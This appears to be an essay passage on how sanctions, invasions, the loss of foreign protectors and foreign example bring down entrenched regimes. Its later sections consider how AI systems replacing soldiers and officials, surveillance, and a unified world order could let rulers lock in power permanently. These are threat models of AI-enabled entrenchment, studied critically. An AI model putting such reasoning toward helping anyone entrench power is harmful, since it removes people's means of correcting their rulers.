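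By July, Jackson found, the surviving government had made no major nuclear concessions. Mojtaba Khamenei held his father's title, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures as making the decisions. On 5 December, Azizi's *Tehran Games* (2026) described Mojtaba as consolidating power, although he had not appeared in public since the February strike wounded him. In August he had appointed Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards during the 1980s war with Iraq, to head the national security council. Azizi reads the appointment as a sign that hardliners close to the new leader are gaining influence.

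Unlike Venezuela, Iran could also hurt the countries attacking it. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries roughly a fifth of the world's seaborne oil, and crude rose above $100 a barrel within two weeks, according to SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026). On 30 November Rezaei said the strait would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to the American naval blockade of Iranian ports. An outsider's willingness to continue a war depends partly on what it costs at home, and Iran could raise that cost by keeping the strait closed.

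Ordinary Iranians have suffered more than anyone. The Washington Institute's *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause* judges that the war left them worse off and the regime still in power. Nine months after the strike, the evidence suggests that the losses of 2026 will not weaken the Islamic Republic enough for Iranians to end it later, though this remains possible.

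### Killing a leader and dismantling a regime

Most of what kept Khamenei in power survived his death. A regime has a procedure for choosing the next leader, a chain of command, a treasury that pays soldiers and officials, and many people who expect to lose their positions or their lives if it falls. In Iran, the constitution gives the task of naming a successor to a body of clerics, the Assembly of Experts, which quickly did so. The Revolutionary Guards lost their commander but kept their ranks, their weapons and their businesses.

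Rajan suggests that whether a regime survives such a strike depends on how deep its institutions go, whether the remaining elite unites, and whether people rally to it as the defender of the nation. She cites research on militant groups, in which those more than forty years old almost never collapsed after losing a leader, while about 29 percent of those less than ten years old did. A state has far more to fall back on than a militant group, and the Islamic Republic was 47 years old. Venezuela's government was weaker on all three counts, in her view, since Maduro kept his generals loyal with money from drug trafficking. Yet most of that government outlasted him too, because its members could keep their positions by cooperating with Washington.

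To dismantle a regime, an intervener has to disarm the security forces, dissolve the ruling party and replace the people who control money and appointments. This requires ground troops, and Iraq showed the danger of doing it with no replacement institutions ready. If the intervener leaves the existing institutions in place, the old rulers will probably keep using them, but destroying them makes the intervener responsible for everything they did, including paying teachers and guarding arms depots.

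An order in which AI systems do much of the governing might have no single official whose death would make a difference, because its operators could run copies of the same system in many places. An outsider would have to gain control of data centres, power supplies and networks, then find people able to run the country without AI or with systems they could trust. This would be more like the occupation of Iraq than the raid on Caracas. Computing infrastructure is already a military target. Azizi lists the dozens of data centres under construction in the Gulf states among the places Rezaei threatened to strike if the war resumed.

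### Whom an intervention serves

Sceptics of intervention argue that foreign powers remove rulers for their own reasons and then install whoever suits them. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argue that even a democratic intervener will prefer a friendly dictator, because an elected government might defy it. The coups in Iran, Guatemala and Chile fit this argument well. So does Trump's treatment of the exiles who had lobbied for action against Iran and Venezuela. *The Exiles Who Sold Trump's Wars* (Puerta Riera and Ziabari, 2026) recounts how he abandoned them once they had helped to make his case.

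Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's argument is too strong as a general rule. Downes and Monten found that a variety of democracies had made real efforts to build democratic institutions in the countries where they intervened, which Peceny counts as evidence against it. Interventions made for selfish reasons can also do people some good. Vietnam and Tanzania went to war because their neighbours had attacked them, and they removed two of the most murderous governments of the century.

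West Germany and Japan are the strongest counterexamples. The Allies fought both countries for their own security, occupied them, disbanded their armed forces and left behind lasting democracies. In Japan the Americans kept the emperor and worked through the existing ministries, but they also broke up the large landed estates, gave women the vote and drafted a constitution that took effect in 1947. Both armies had surrendered on orders from above, and neither occupation faced a serious insurgency. Self-government also served American interests, because the United States wanted stable and prosperous allies against the Soviet Union.

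Monten and Downes reply that these countries had advantages few others share. Both were industrialised, with little ethnic division and some experience of elected government. Japan's prime minister in the first winter of the occupation, Kijūrō Shidehara, had served as foreign minister in the party cabinets of the 1920s. The liberations of France, Belgium and the Netherlands are also weak evidence about building democracy from outside, since the Allies were restoring governments that Germany had interrupted a few years before.

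East Germany suggests that favourable conditions are not enough either. It shared a language and recent history with the western zones and had a similar level of industry, but the Soviet Union wanted a communist ally and built a dictatorship there. The outcomes differed largely because of what each occupying power was willing to accept, so people who depend on an outsider for rescue also depend on that outsider's plans for them.

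Even a willing occupier needed years. The Allies had to defeat Germany and Japan completely before the occupations could begin. American control of Japan then lasted until 1952, and West Germany did not recover most of its sovereignty until 1955.

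## Pressure without invasion: sanctions, lost protectors and foreign example

Foreign governments put pressure on entrenched rulers far more often than they invade. They can cut off a ruler's income, stop protecting him or supply his opponents. A freer or richer country can also weaken a regime by example alone, because people under that regime can see another way to live. In each case the pressure starts abroad but works only if someone inside the country responds, as when an officer ignores an order to shoot or a businessman opens talks with the opposition.

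### Sanctions and the money that pays supporters

Economic sanctions are limits that one government places on trade, finance, travel or arms sales to make another government change its behaviour. They can threaten a dictator because he has to reward the people who keep him in office. Army officers expect salaries and contracts, and friendly businessmen expect import licences. Much of the money for these rewards comes from exports, foreign loans and aid. If foreign governments close their markets and banks, the ruler has less to hand out, and some supporters may decide they would do better under someone else. Hardship may also lead ordinary people to protest, and his supporters then have to decide how far they will go to defend him.

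This chain can break in several places. Other countries may undo the pressure by buying what the sanctioning countries refuse. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent, relative to its trade with countries that did not. Meanwhile the costs of trading with China, India and Turkey fell, possibly by enough to leave Russia no worse off. By early 2023 China and India were taking about three-quarters of Russia's crude oil exports, up from 26 percent in 2021, according to figures quoted in *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024).

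A ruler can also pass the losses on to people he doesn't need. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) notes that under the sanctions against white-ruled Rhodesia, black incomes fell while white living standards rose. Sanctions cut Iraq's national product by 48 percent for over five years after 1990. Saddam Hussein protected his most loyal supporters at the expense of other Iraqis and stayed in power until the invasion of 2003.

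Estimates of how often sanctions succeed vary widely. In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a "somewhat successful" result with a "modest" contribution was enough. By this measure, 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 succeeded, or about a third. Sanctions meant to destabilise a government succeeded more often, in 11 of 21 cases.

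Pape reviewed the same 40 successes and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to force, found no meaningful concession in eight, set aside six as trade disputes and left three undecided. He rejected all 11 destabilisation cases. Five of those governments, including Iran's and Chile's, fell in US-sponsored coups. The Tanzanian army defeated Idi Amin, and the Sandinista guerrillas defeated Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua. Threats of force decided the outcome in Rhodesia and the Dominican Republic. Finland's quarrel with the Soviet Union was about trade, and in Lesotho, South African commando raids made it impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

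Three of the five successes that Pape kept were over small matters, such as the location of Canada's embassy in Israel. Of the five, Nepal's case came closest to a change of regime. India partly closed the border in 1989 because Nepal had bought anti-aircraft guns from China, and 13 months later the king surrendered power to a pro-democratic government. Pape regards this mainly as a domestic crisis, since a wave of general strikes brought the old regime down.

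Much of the disagreement is about when to credit sanctions with a success. Pape gives them no credit if a more credible explanation exists, and he always treats military conquest as more credible. That is a fair test of whether sanctions can replace an army, but it misses cases in which the two work together. He accepts that losing its usual source of weapons weakened Somoza's National Guard in Nicaragua in 1979, but he counts this as military pressure. Elliott defended the original study the year after Pape's critique, and he answered her in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

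Later counts have not settled how often sanctions work. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007) expanded the collection to 174 case studies. Hufbauer extended the figures to 2014 in an essay for Cato Unbound and found that sanctions had succeeded in a third of 224 episodes. Attempts to change a regime or bring democracy succeeded in 7 of 17 episodes before 1970 and in 22 of 73 after that. Sanctions worked against 27 percent of autocracies and 47 percent of democracies, and they worked far better against friends than against enemies. This makes sense if the pressure depends on existing ties, because a country that trades little with its enemies has little to lose from their sanctions.

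In a 2025 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Felbermayr and colleagues put the usual estimate of sanctions' success rate at about a quarter. They also describe a database of 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. In 95 of these, the stated aim was to destabilise a regime, and such efforts failed more often than they succeeded. Sanctions with this aim made up more than a fifth of the total in the 1950s but have almost disappeared since. Defending human rights is now the most common aim, and about 40 percent of those cases ended in total or partial success. The database relies partly on announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, which may lower their demands over the years and then declare success.

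The success rate of sanctions rises to more than half when threats are included. Rulers who would give in to sanctions have a reason to do so before the sanctions begin, so those who actually face them are disproportionately the stubborn ones. This is a good argument about demands a ruler can accept, such as releasing prisoners. It is much weaker when the demand is that he leave office, since he may lose his freedom or his life if he agrees.

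In *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), Pablo Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions against autocracies between 1960 and 1997 made personalist rulers more likely to lose power. Such rulers govern through relatives and cronies, without a strong party or officer corps to restrain them. Sanctions had little effect on how long leaders lasted in one-party and military regimes. Escribà-Folch and Wright argue that personalist rulers rely heavily on foreign aid and taxes on trade to buy support, while one-party and military regimes are better at raising other taxes and shifting the money toward loyal groups and repression. Sanctions thus seem to work best against rulers who depend on buying support. Even when such a ruler falls, the successor may be an officer from the same circle.

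Governments now often aim sanctions at individuals, using travel bans and frozen bank accounts. They hope officials will abandon a ruler if serving him brings these penalties. But a ruler who distrusts his officials may respond by taking power away from them, which leaves him weaker against protesters. If he trusts them, he may give them more power, at some risk of a coup, and this may lead to harsher repression of the population.

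### South Africa

The end of white rule in South Africa is probably the best-known example of successful sanctions. The United Nations imposed an arms embargo in 1977, but private lenders did the most economic damage. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, the currency fell sharply, and the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The US Congress passed broad trade and investment sanctions the next year, over President Reagan's veto.

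In September 1985, South African businessmen led by the chairman of the mining company Anglo American flew to Zambia to meet leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), a banned liberation movement. This is close to what the theory of sanctions predicts, since people whose wealth helped sustain the state had begun looking for an alternative to its policy.

But the banks had been reacting to events inside the country. An uprising had spread through the black townships since September 1984, and the government had declared a state of emergency in July 1985. Lenders were worried about losing their money, and television pictures of the unrest drove much of the foreign campaign for sanctions. Black trade unions were also organising some of the largest strikes in the country's history. The debt crisis might not have happened without this resistance, and it may have made the government give in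 to the resistance sooner.

Other changes came at the same time. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990, three months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and later said that the collapse of Soviet communism had made the step much less risky. In *Sanctions on South Africa: What Did They Do?* (1999), the economist Philip Levy gives most of the credit for ending apartheid to internal opposition, the system's growing economic cost and the end of the Soviet threat. He thinks the trade sanctions had little economic effect.

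Pape is generally sceptical of sanctions, but suggests why South Africa may have been unusually vulnerable to them. A fifth of the population already received three-quarters of the national income, so the government could not easily protect its white supporters by taking more from black South Africans, who had so little left. Iraq's rulers were better placed because they had spent two decades redistributing land and building a welfare state, and so had benefits they could withdraw from the rest of the population.

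Financial pressure probably hastened the negotiations in South Africa, but nobody can say by how much, because the strikes, the debt crisis and the end of the Cold War all fell within about five years, and there is no comparable case to help separate their effects. The sanctions would have achieved little without a movement that could make the country hard to govern and then contest an election, which the ANC won in 1994.

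### When a protector leaves

Some rulers survive because a foreign army backs them. Even when that army stays in barracks, local police obey because they expect reinforcements, and opponents stay at home because they expect to lose. If the protector leaves, the ruler's own forces have to decide whether to fight for him without foreign help, and everyone else tries to guess what they will decide.

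For four decades the communist governments of Eastern Europe had this kind of backing from Moscow. Soviet tanks put down an East German workers' revolt in 1953 and the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and in 1968 they ended an attempt by Czechoslovakia's own communist leaders to loosen controls. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev justified the 1968 invasion by claiming a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, a policy known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Mikhail Gorbachev abandoned it. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every country must be free to choose its system, and he announced that he would withdraw some Soviet troops from Eastern Europe.

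Poland tested this first. In June 1989 Solidarity, the trade union movement that the government had banned under martial law, won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest. By September it led the government, and Moscow did nothing to stop it. In East Germany, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October. The authorities had gathered police and armed militia but did not use them, and the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers stationed in the country stayed in their barracks. On 18 October the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened.

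The United States imposed sanctions on Poland in 1981, after the declaration of martial law, and Hufbauer and his co-authors counted them as a success. Pape disagrees because Poland did not democratise until Gorbachev dropped the Brezhnev Doctrine. The order of events supports him. The United States lifted its last sanctions in February 1987, while the communist government was still in place, and that government fell within months of losing its Soviet guarantee.

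The withdrawal of that guarantee in 1989 was decisive mainly where Moscow had been holding the regime up, and in that sense Gorbachev was ending an old foreign intervention more than starting a new one. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, had not relied on the guarantee. Soviet troops had left his country in 1958, and in December 1989 he ordered his forces to shoot at protesters. He fell only after his army changed sides. China's leaders did not depend on Moscow either. On the day Poland voted, their soldiers were clearing the last protesters from Tiananmen Square after killing hundreds of people or more, and the Communist Party kept power.

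Most of these countries regained self-government quickly. By the end of 1990, East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland had all held free national elections. Because their own people had removed the old rulers, the new governments didn't have to please an occupying power or fear a scattered army.

Syria in 2024 had a similar beginning but a less democratic result. Bashar al-Assad had survived a civil war since 2011 with the help of Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from September 2015, the Russian air force. By late 2024 Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leaders. On 27 November rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that governed the north-western province of Idlib, launched an offensive and took Aleppo within days. Russian aircraft bombed the rebels, but neither Russia nor Iran sent the forces that had rescued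 Assad before.

Assad's army barely fought. Inflation had made soldiers' wages almost worthless, and the 50 percent pay rise he ordered on 4 December came too late to change their minds. Many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. On 8 December the rebels entered Damascus and Assad fled to Moscow, ending more than 50 years of rule by his family.

The lost protectors were only part of the explanation. Years of war and sanctions had drained the treasury, and Turkish troops had shielded Idlib long enough for the rebels to build a disciplined force there. Their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025. Ordinary Syrians did not vote when a new parliament was chosen that October. Local committees selected two-thirds of the members, and al-Sharaa had the right to appoint the rest. As in Eastern Europe, power passed to whoever had an organisation ready, but in Syria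 that was an armed group.

### Money, arms and sanctuary for opponents

Outsiders can also strengthen a ruler's opponents directly. Weapons let the opponents fight a better-equipped army, money supports those who have given up paid work, and a base across the border gives them somewhere to train and recover. The ruler must then spend more on fighting, and his soldiers run a greater risk when they obey him.

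Rhodesia shows how much a foreign base can matter. For ten years after sanctions were imposed in 1965, the white government contained the guerrillas without much trouble. Then Portugal gave up its neighbouring colony of Mozambique, and from the mid-1970s the guerrillas could operate from there with more Soviet and Chinese aid. The government's military and economic position worsened rapidly until it sought terms, so Pape credits the guerrillas with ending white rule in 1979. South Africa, Rhodesia's last important friend, had also been pressing the government to settle. Foreign bases and aid can also prolong a war without freeing anyone, as they did for the Khmer Rouge on the Thai border.

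Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often. Support from a foreign state improved the chances of violent campaigns but made no clear difference to nonviolent ones.

The difference probably comes from what each kind of campaign needs. An armed group can turn a shipment of missiles into a military advantage fairly directly. A protest movement needs large numbers of people, including some the police and soldiers know personally. Foreign money cannot easily buy their support, and may put them off if the government can portray the organisers as agents of another country. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected.

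These results are hard to interpret because foreign states do not choose at random whom to support. If they prefer rebels who already look strong, the figures overstate how much their aid helps. If they step in mainly when rebels are close to defeat, the figures understate it.

### Foreign example

The fourth kind of pressure requires no decision by a foreign government. A regime usually claims that its people live well, or at least that any alternative would be worse. If people can see a neighbouring country doing better under a different system, they may stop believing this. Some of them are officials and soldiers, who may then be slower to defend the regime. News of a successful revolt elsewhere can also persuade people that their own might work, as it did across Europe in 1848. The economist Bryan Caplan relies on foreign example in his argument against world government.

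Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television strengthened the East German regime, although scholars and politicians had long assumed the opposite. East Germany should have been an ideal place for a foreign example to weaken a regime, since its people shared a language with a richer democracy next door and most of them could watch that democracy's television every evening.

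People who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch West German television, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading. Kern and Hainmueller used geography to avoid this problem. Hills and distance kept West German signals out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, so whether people there could watch had little to do with their politics. The opinion data came from an East German research institute's survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989. The institute gave unmarked questionnaires to groups and collected them in a sealed urn, so that respondents could see that nobody would trace their answers.

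Access to West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life in their country and more supportive of the regime. Kern and Hainmueller think this was because Western films and shows entertained people and made life easier to bear in a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs. Records of applications to leave the country are consistent with greater satisfaction, and files from the ruling party and the secret police show that the leadership knew about the calming effect.

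Some respondents may still have hidden their views, but this would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden hid them more or less than people elsewhere. A larger limitation is that the survey ended nine months before the Wall opened, so television might have calmed people in ordinary times and still helped spread protest once a crisis began. Kern examined that possibility in a later article and again found no such effect, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011).

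These studies weaken the case for foreign broadcasting more than the case for foreign example. People in Dresden also knew that West Germany existed and was richer, and many had relatives there. The studies compare East Germans with and without the broadcasts, so they cannot show what East Germans would have thought if there had been no West Germany. In the summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. They could leave because they had somewhere better to go, and their departure embarrassed the regime and encouraged those who stayed to demand changes.

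### The people a ruler needs

None of these pressures removes a ruler by itself. Sanctions matter if they leave him unable to pay people he needs. The loss of a protector matters if his own soldiers won't fight alone, and aid to opponents matters if it makes fighting on too dangerous or hopeless for those soldiers. Foreign example matters if it reaches people whose obedience or labour the regime needs. In Leipzig, Damascus and Johannesburg, the ruler's position weakened when enough of these people stopped cooperating.

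Rulers have long tried to depend on fewer of their subjects. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which governs a mostly Shia population, recruited many of its police and soldiers from Pakistan and other Sunni-majority countries. When mass protests broke out in 2011, these recruits had few ties to the protesters. Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the monarchy, which survived. A few weeks earlier, Tunisia's army had refused to protect the country's president from similar protests, and he had fled. Bahrain's rulers still depended on people, but they had chosen people whom the protesters would find hard to win over.

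AI systems that did the policing, fighting and producing could take this much further. Sanctions would lose much of their force because there would be few officers or businessmen whose loyalty the ruler had to buy. Foreign governments might still stop the machines by cutting off chips, spare parts or fuel. Pape distinguishes sanctions, meant to change a government's mind, from economic warfare, meant to reduce its military strength. A chip embargo would be closer to economic warfare, and it would work only if the ruler could not make the chips at home or buy them elsewhere.

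Aid to opponents would become less effective for a similar reason. Guerrillas and protesters often win by persuading soldiers to desert or by making the economy unworkable through strikes. Machines would not desert unless someone tampered with them, and a strike does little damage where the strikers' work is no longer needed. Foreign weapons might still help rebels destroy the systems or seize control of them, but the rebels would then need something much closer to a military victory.

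Foreign example would still change what people believed, but their beliefs would matter less to a ruler who needed neither their work nor their loyalty. It might have more effect on the few people, if any, who still supervised the machines.

Losing a protector could remain as dangerous for a government as it was in 1989. A government that ran its police and army on AI systems supplied from abroad would depend on the supplier much as Honecker depended on Moscow. A supplier that could switch the systems off could bring the government down without sending troops. This would help the population only if humans still controlled the supplier and were willing to use that power, and if someone inside the country was ready to govern.

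## What is lost when one order covers the world

An invading army needs somewhere to set out from, and a government in exile needs a country that will take it in. East Germans could leave through Hungary in 1989 because Austria was across the border. In a unified order, where one power rules the whole world, no such places exist. Writers worried about this long before anyone worried about AI, and their arguments help show which of a ruler's advantages come from having no neighbours and which come from AI.

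### Rulers without free neighbours

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asked whether a totalitarian state, one that demands complete obedience from its whole population, could last for a very long time. The main twentieth-century examples did not. In a draft passage on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving toward a market economy after Mao died. He asked whether such states are bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. If it was luck, later rulers could study these failures and avoid repeating them.

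Caplan thinks the answer depends mostly on succession. The founder of a regime dies, and the next leader may believe in it less. A careful regime would raise its future leaders away from anything that could weaken their faith. But as long as it has free rivals, this isolation would leave it dangerously far behind them. Somebody has to read foreign scientific journals and negotiate with foreign governments, and people who do this well tend to be promoted. The Soviet authorities, for example, sent Alexander Yakovlev to Columbia University in New York as an exchange student in 1958, and from 1973 he spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. He later became one of Mikhail Gorbachev's closest advisers and a main architect of the policy of openness that loosened the party's control.

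If Caplan is right, free countries can weaken a dictatorship without attacking it or even meaning to. The lists of regime endings record the Soviet collapse as domestic, so they would miss this influence. The small share of autocracies that fell to foreign force since 1946 would then understate what foreigners contributed. The studies of West German television, which found that it made East Germans more content, are a weak test of Caplan's idea because they mainly covered teenagers and young adults, while his argument is about the few people who might one day run the country.

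A world government would face no foreign army and would not have to expose its future leaders to a freer society. For this reason, Caplan considers movement toward world government the great political danger. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he quotes his chapter's estimate of a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In the chapter, his probability falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, but the gap between the last two shows that much of his worry is about the loss of outside countries.

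80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers aimed at large global problems, is less worried. Its *Stable totalitarianism* roughly estimates the risk at below 1 percent over about the next century. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about half a percent per century. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls the danger much lower than Caplan's figure, partly because the organisation expects other countries to resist any attempt at world domination. That makes a unified order less likely to form, but it gives little reason for confidence about what would happen afterwards, when those countries would no longer be independent.

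Caplan also warns that exaggerated fear of other disasters could lead people to accept a world government. 80,000 Hours takes this seriously but thinks strong international institutions may be needed against some global threats. It does not claim to know how to balance the two risks. Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over his scenario.

Immanuel Kant had a similar worry in the 1790s, and preferred a world of separate states, even with the wars they would fight, to a single power that had absorbed the others. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, attributes this preference partly to the way competition restrains rulers. A ruler with rivals has to leave merchants and manufacturers enough freedom to prosper, because he may need the wealth in a war. In time, that freedom also lets people become educated and argue about how he governs. A ruler of the whole world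 would have no such reason to allow this freedom. Fang adds that the business of a world state would be so remote from most people's lives that few would stay interested in it.

Pauline Kleingeld, another Kant scholar, instead thinks Kant objected only to creating a world state by force. If Fang's reading is correct, foreign rivals give a fairly decent government a reason to stay decent, besides bringing down bad ones.

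### Machines in place of supporters

Caplan's world government would still need people to run it, and those people might change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what would happen if such people were no longer needed. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper covers the main reasons states have been unstable in the past and which of those would remain.

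The first thing lost is foreign intervention. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish invaders and their native allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also force change without fighting. Japan had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Japan could keep such a policy only until another country arrived with better weapons, a threat that a world government would never face.

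Leaders' deaths might also stop mattering, since AI systems do not age and their operators can store copies in many places. It is unclear how much difference this would make. Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But the paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons before old age would remove them. Sandberg's figure is about individual rulers, but Caplan is more concerned with how long a system outlasts them.

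Rebellion can succeed in two ways. Soldiers and police may join it or stand aside, as they did in Leipzig and Damascus, or the rebels may be strong enough to win even if the regime's supporters stay loyal. Replacing those supporters with aligned AI would close off the first route. A dominant institution could close off the second through surveillance. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced AI chips, which together could do at least roughly as much computation as a human brain. There were not enough chips to assign an AI watcher to every person on Earth, but Finnveden and his colleagues expect that a rich society with AGI could afford to do so.

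They doubt a dominant institution would need to go so far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control. People could otherwise say and do more or less what they liked, because their opinions would not threaten it. The institution could even allow elections that changed its policies, in which case its power would not be entrenched in the sense used here. A single world order need not be a tyranny, but if it became one, its subjects would have very few ways out.

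In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a ruling power could write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and put that AGI in charge of the army and police. The ruling power would store copies of the AGI in several locations and occasionally start up the original version to check whether the working systems had drifted from their instructions. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a question arose about the US Constitution.

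MacAskill also imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his own mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Such a regime could have lasted indefinitely, he writes, if nobody outside had interfered. That is a demanding condition for the Soviet Union, which had powerful enemies. A world government or a country with no serious rivals would meet it automatically, because it would no longer face what he calls "one historically important source of pressure to change". He adds that very strong defences could similarly protect several separate powers from one another.

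### How much longer a regime would last

How much longer a regime lasts without outside enemies depends heavily on the threats it faces at home. The formula applied earlier to postwar autocracies treats the inside and outside risks as constant and independent. Under it, a regime with a yearly inside risk *a* and outside risk *b* has an expected life of 1 / (*a* + *b*) years. Removing the outside risk multiplies that life by 1 + *b*/*a*. The table keeps the outside risk at 1 percent a year and varies the inside risk.

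| Inside risk per year | Expected life with outsiders | Expected life without outsiders | Chance of lasting 1,000 years without outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 years | 25 years | almost none |
| 1% | 50 years | 100 years | about 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 91 years | 1,000 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99 years | 10,000 years | 90% |

The same foreign threat shortens the expected life of the regime in the top row by five years and that of the regime in the bottom row by about 9,900. When people at home can still overthrow a ruler, they will probably do it before any foreigner does. With an outside risk of 1 percent a year, each of the four regimes has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years.

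These figures also show how demanding Caplan's scenario is. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime must keep its total risk of falling below about 0.07 percent a year. The average autocracy since 1946 has had an annual risk of 4.9 percent, about seventy times as high, and very little of that came from foreign force. A world government with the domestic troubles of an ordinary dictatorship would soon fall, even without neighbours. The lack of outsiders is frightening only if something else, such as aligned AI, has made the ruler safe from domestic threats.

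The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that the two risks are independent, because outsiders often affect the inside risk. Mozambique gave Rhodesia's guerrillas a base, and Western countries gave Soviet officials something to compare their own system with. Suppose that half of a 4 percent inside risk comes from influences like these. If the outsiders disappear, the inside risk falls to 2 percent, and the regime's expected life rises from the 25 years in the table to 50.

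A foreign enemy can also make a ruler safer by frightening his supporters into sticking together. If the enemy's disappearance raised the inside risk from 4 to 6 percent, the regime's expected life would drop from 20 years to about 17. A ruler benefits from losing his foreign enemies only if the inside risk rises by less than the outside risk falls. An ordinary dictator could easily end up worse off. The ruler in the bottom row would be worse off only if his inside risk rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 percent to more than 1 percent.

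### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime that faces a constant risk of collapse, however small, will eventually fall. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a way a ruler might avoid this. Suppose the leaders of a world government are secure for only ten years. They use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for the next forty, and so on.

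Suppose the chance of falling is 10 percent in the first of these periods and halves in each later one. To find the chance that the order never falls, multiply the chances of surviving each period:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

About 81 percent of such orders would last forever. Nearly all of the other 19 percent would fall early, more than half of them in the first period. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, only 35 percent would survive ten periods and about half a percent fifty.

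An order has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of falling shrinks fast enough that the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. Halving the risk each period does this, because 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on never add up to more than 20 percent. If the risk instead went from 10 percent to 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent, always 10 percent divided by the number of the period, the total would grow without limit and every order would eventually fall, although some would take an extremely long time.

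Outsiders can prevent leaders from ever making their power permanent. If leaders face a 1 percent risk each year of losing power to outsiders, the risk is about 10 percent over the first ten years, 18 percent over the next twenty and 33 percent over the forty after that, however well they control their own population. To keep the risk from growing over these longer periods, they would have to conquer their rivals, make them harmless or deter them more and more reliably. Leaders of a unified global order don't have to do this because they have no outside rivals.

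It might be hard to tell when an order had become entrenched. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a ruling group could add to its security gradually, without paying for everything at the start, having all the technology ready, or deciding at once which values to preserve. People who might have fought a permanent dictatorship could accept ten years of emergency powers, then twenty more. When the danger became clear, the easiest time to overthrow the order might already have passed.

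There is little historical evidence of a risk that keeps halving. One of the two studies of ancient states described earlier found a constant risk, and the other found that it rose for about two centuries. MacAskill accepts that societies have been in flux so far, but argues that rulers have always lacked the means to prevent it, because they died, could not control what the next generation believed and kept being surprised by new inventions. His best historical example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its founders' values for more than two centuries. But Americans fought a civil war and amended the document many times in that period, and MacAskill says only that those values might now last for an extremely long time.

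### Asteroids, settlers and aliens

An order that governed the whole Earth would still face some dangers from outside. Finnveden and his co-authors discuss natural disasters, people who settle elsewhere in space and alien civilisations. They think a well-prepared institution could survive or prevent nearly all of these for millions of years.

Local disasters would do little harm if the institution kept copies of its AI systems, records and equipment around the world. Disasters large enough to destroy everything are rare. The paper cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation this century, or about 0.0001 percent a year. Adding this risk to the bottom row of the table in place of foreign enemies would shorten the regime's expected life from 10,000 years to about 9,900.

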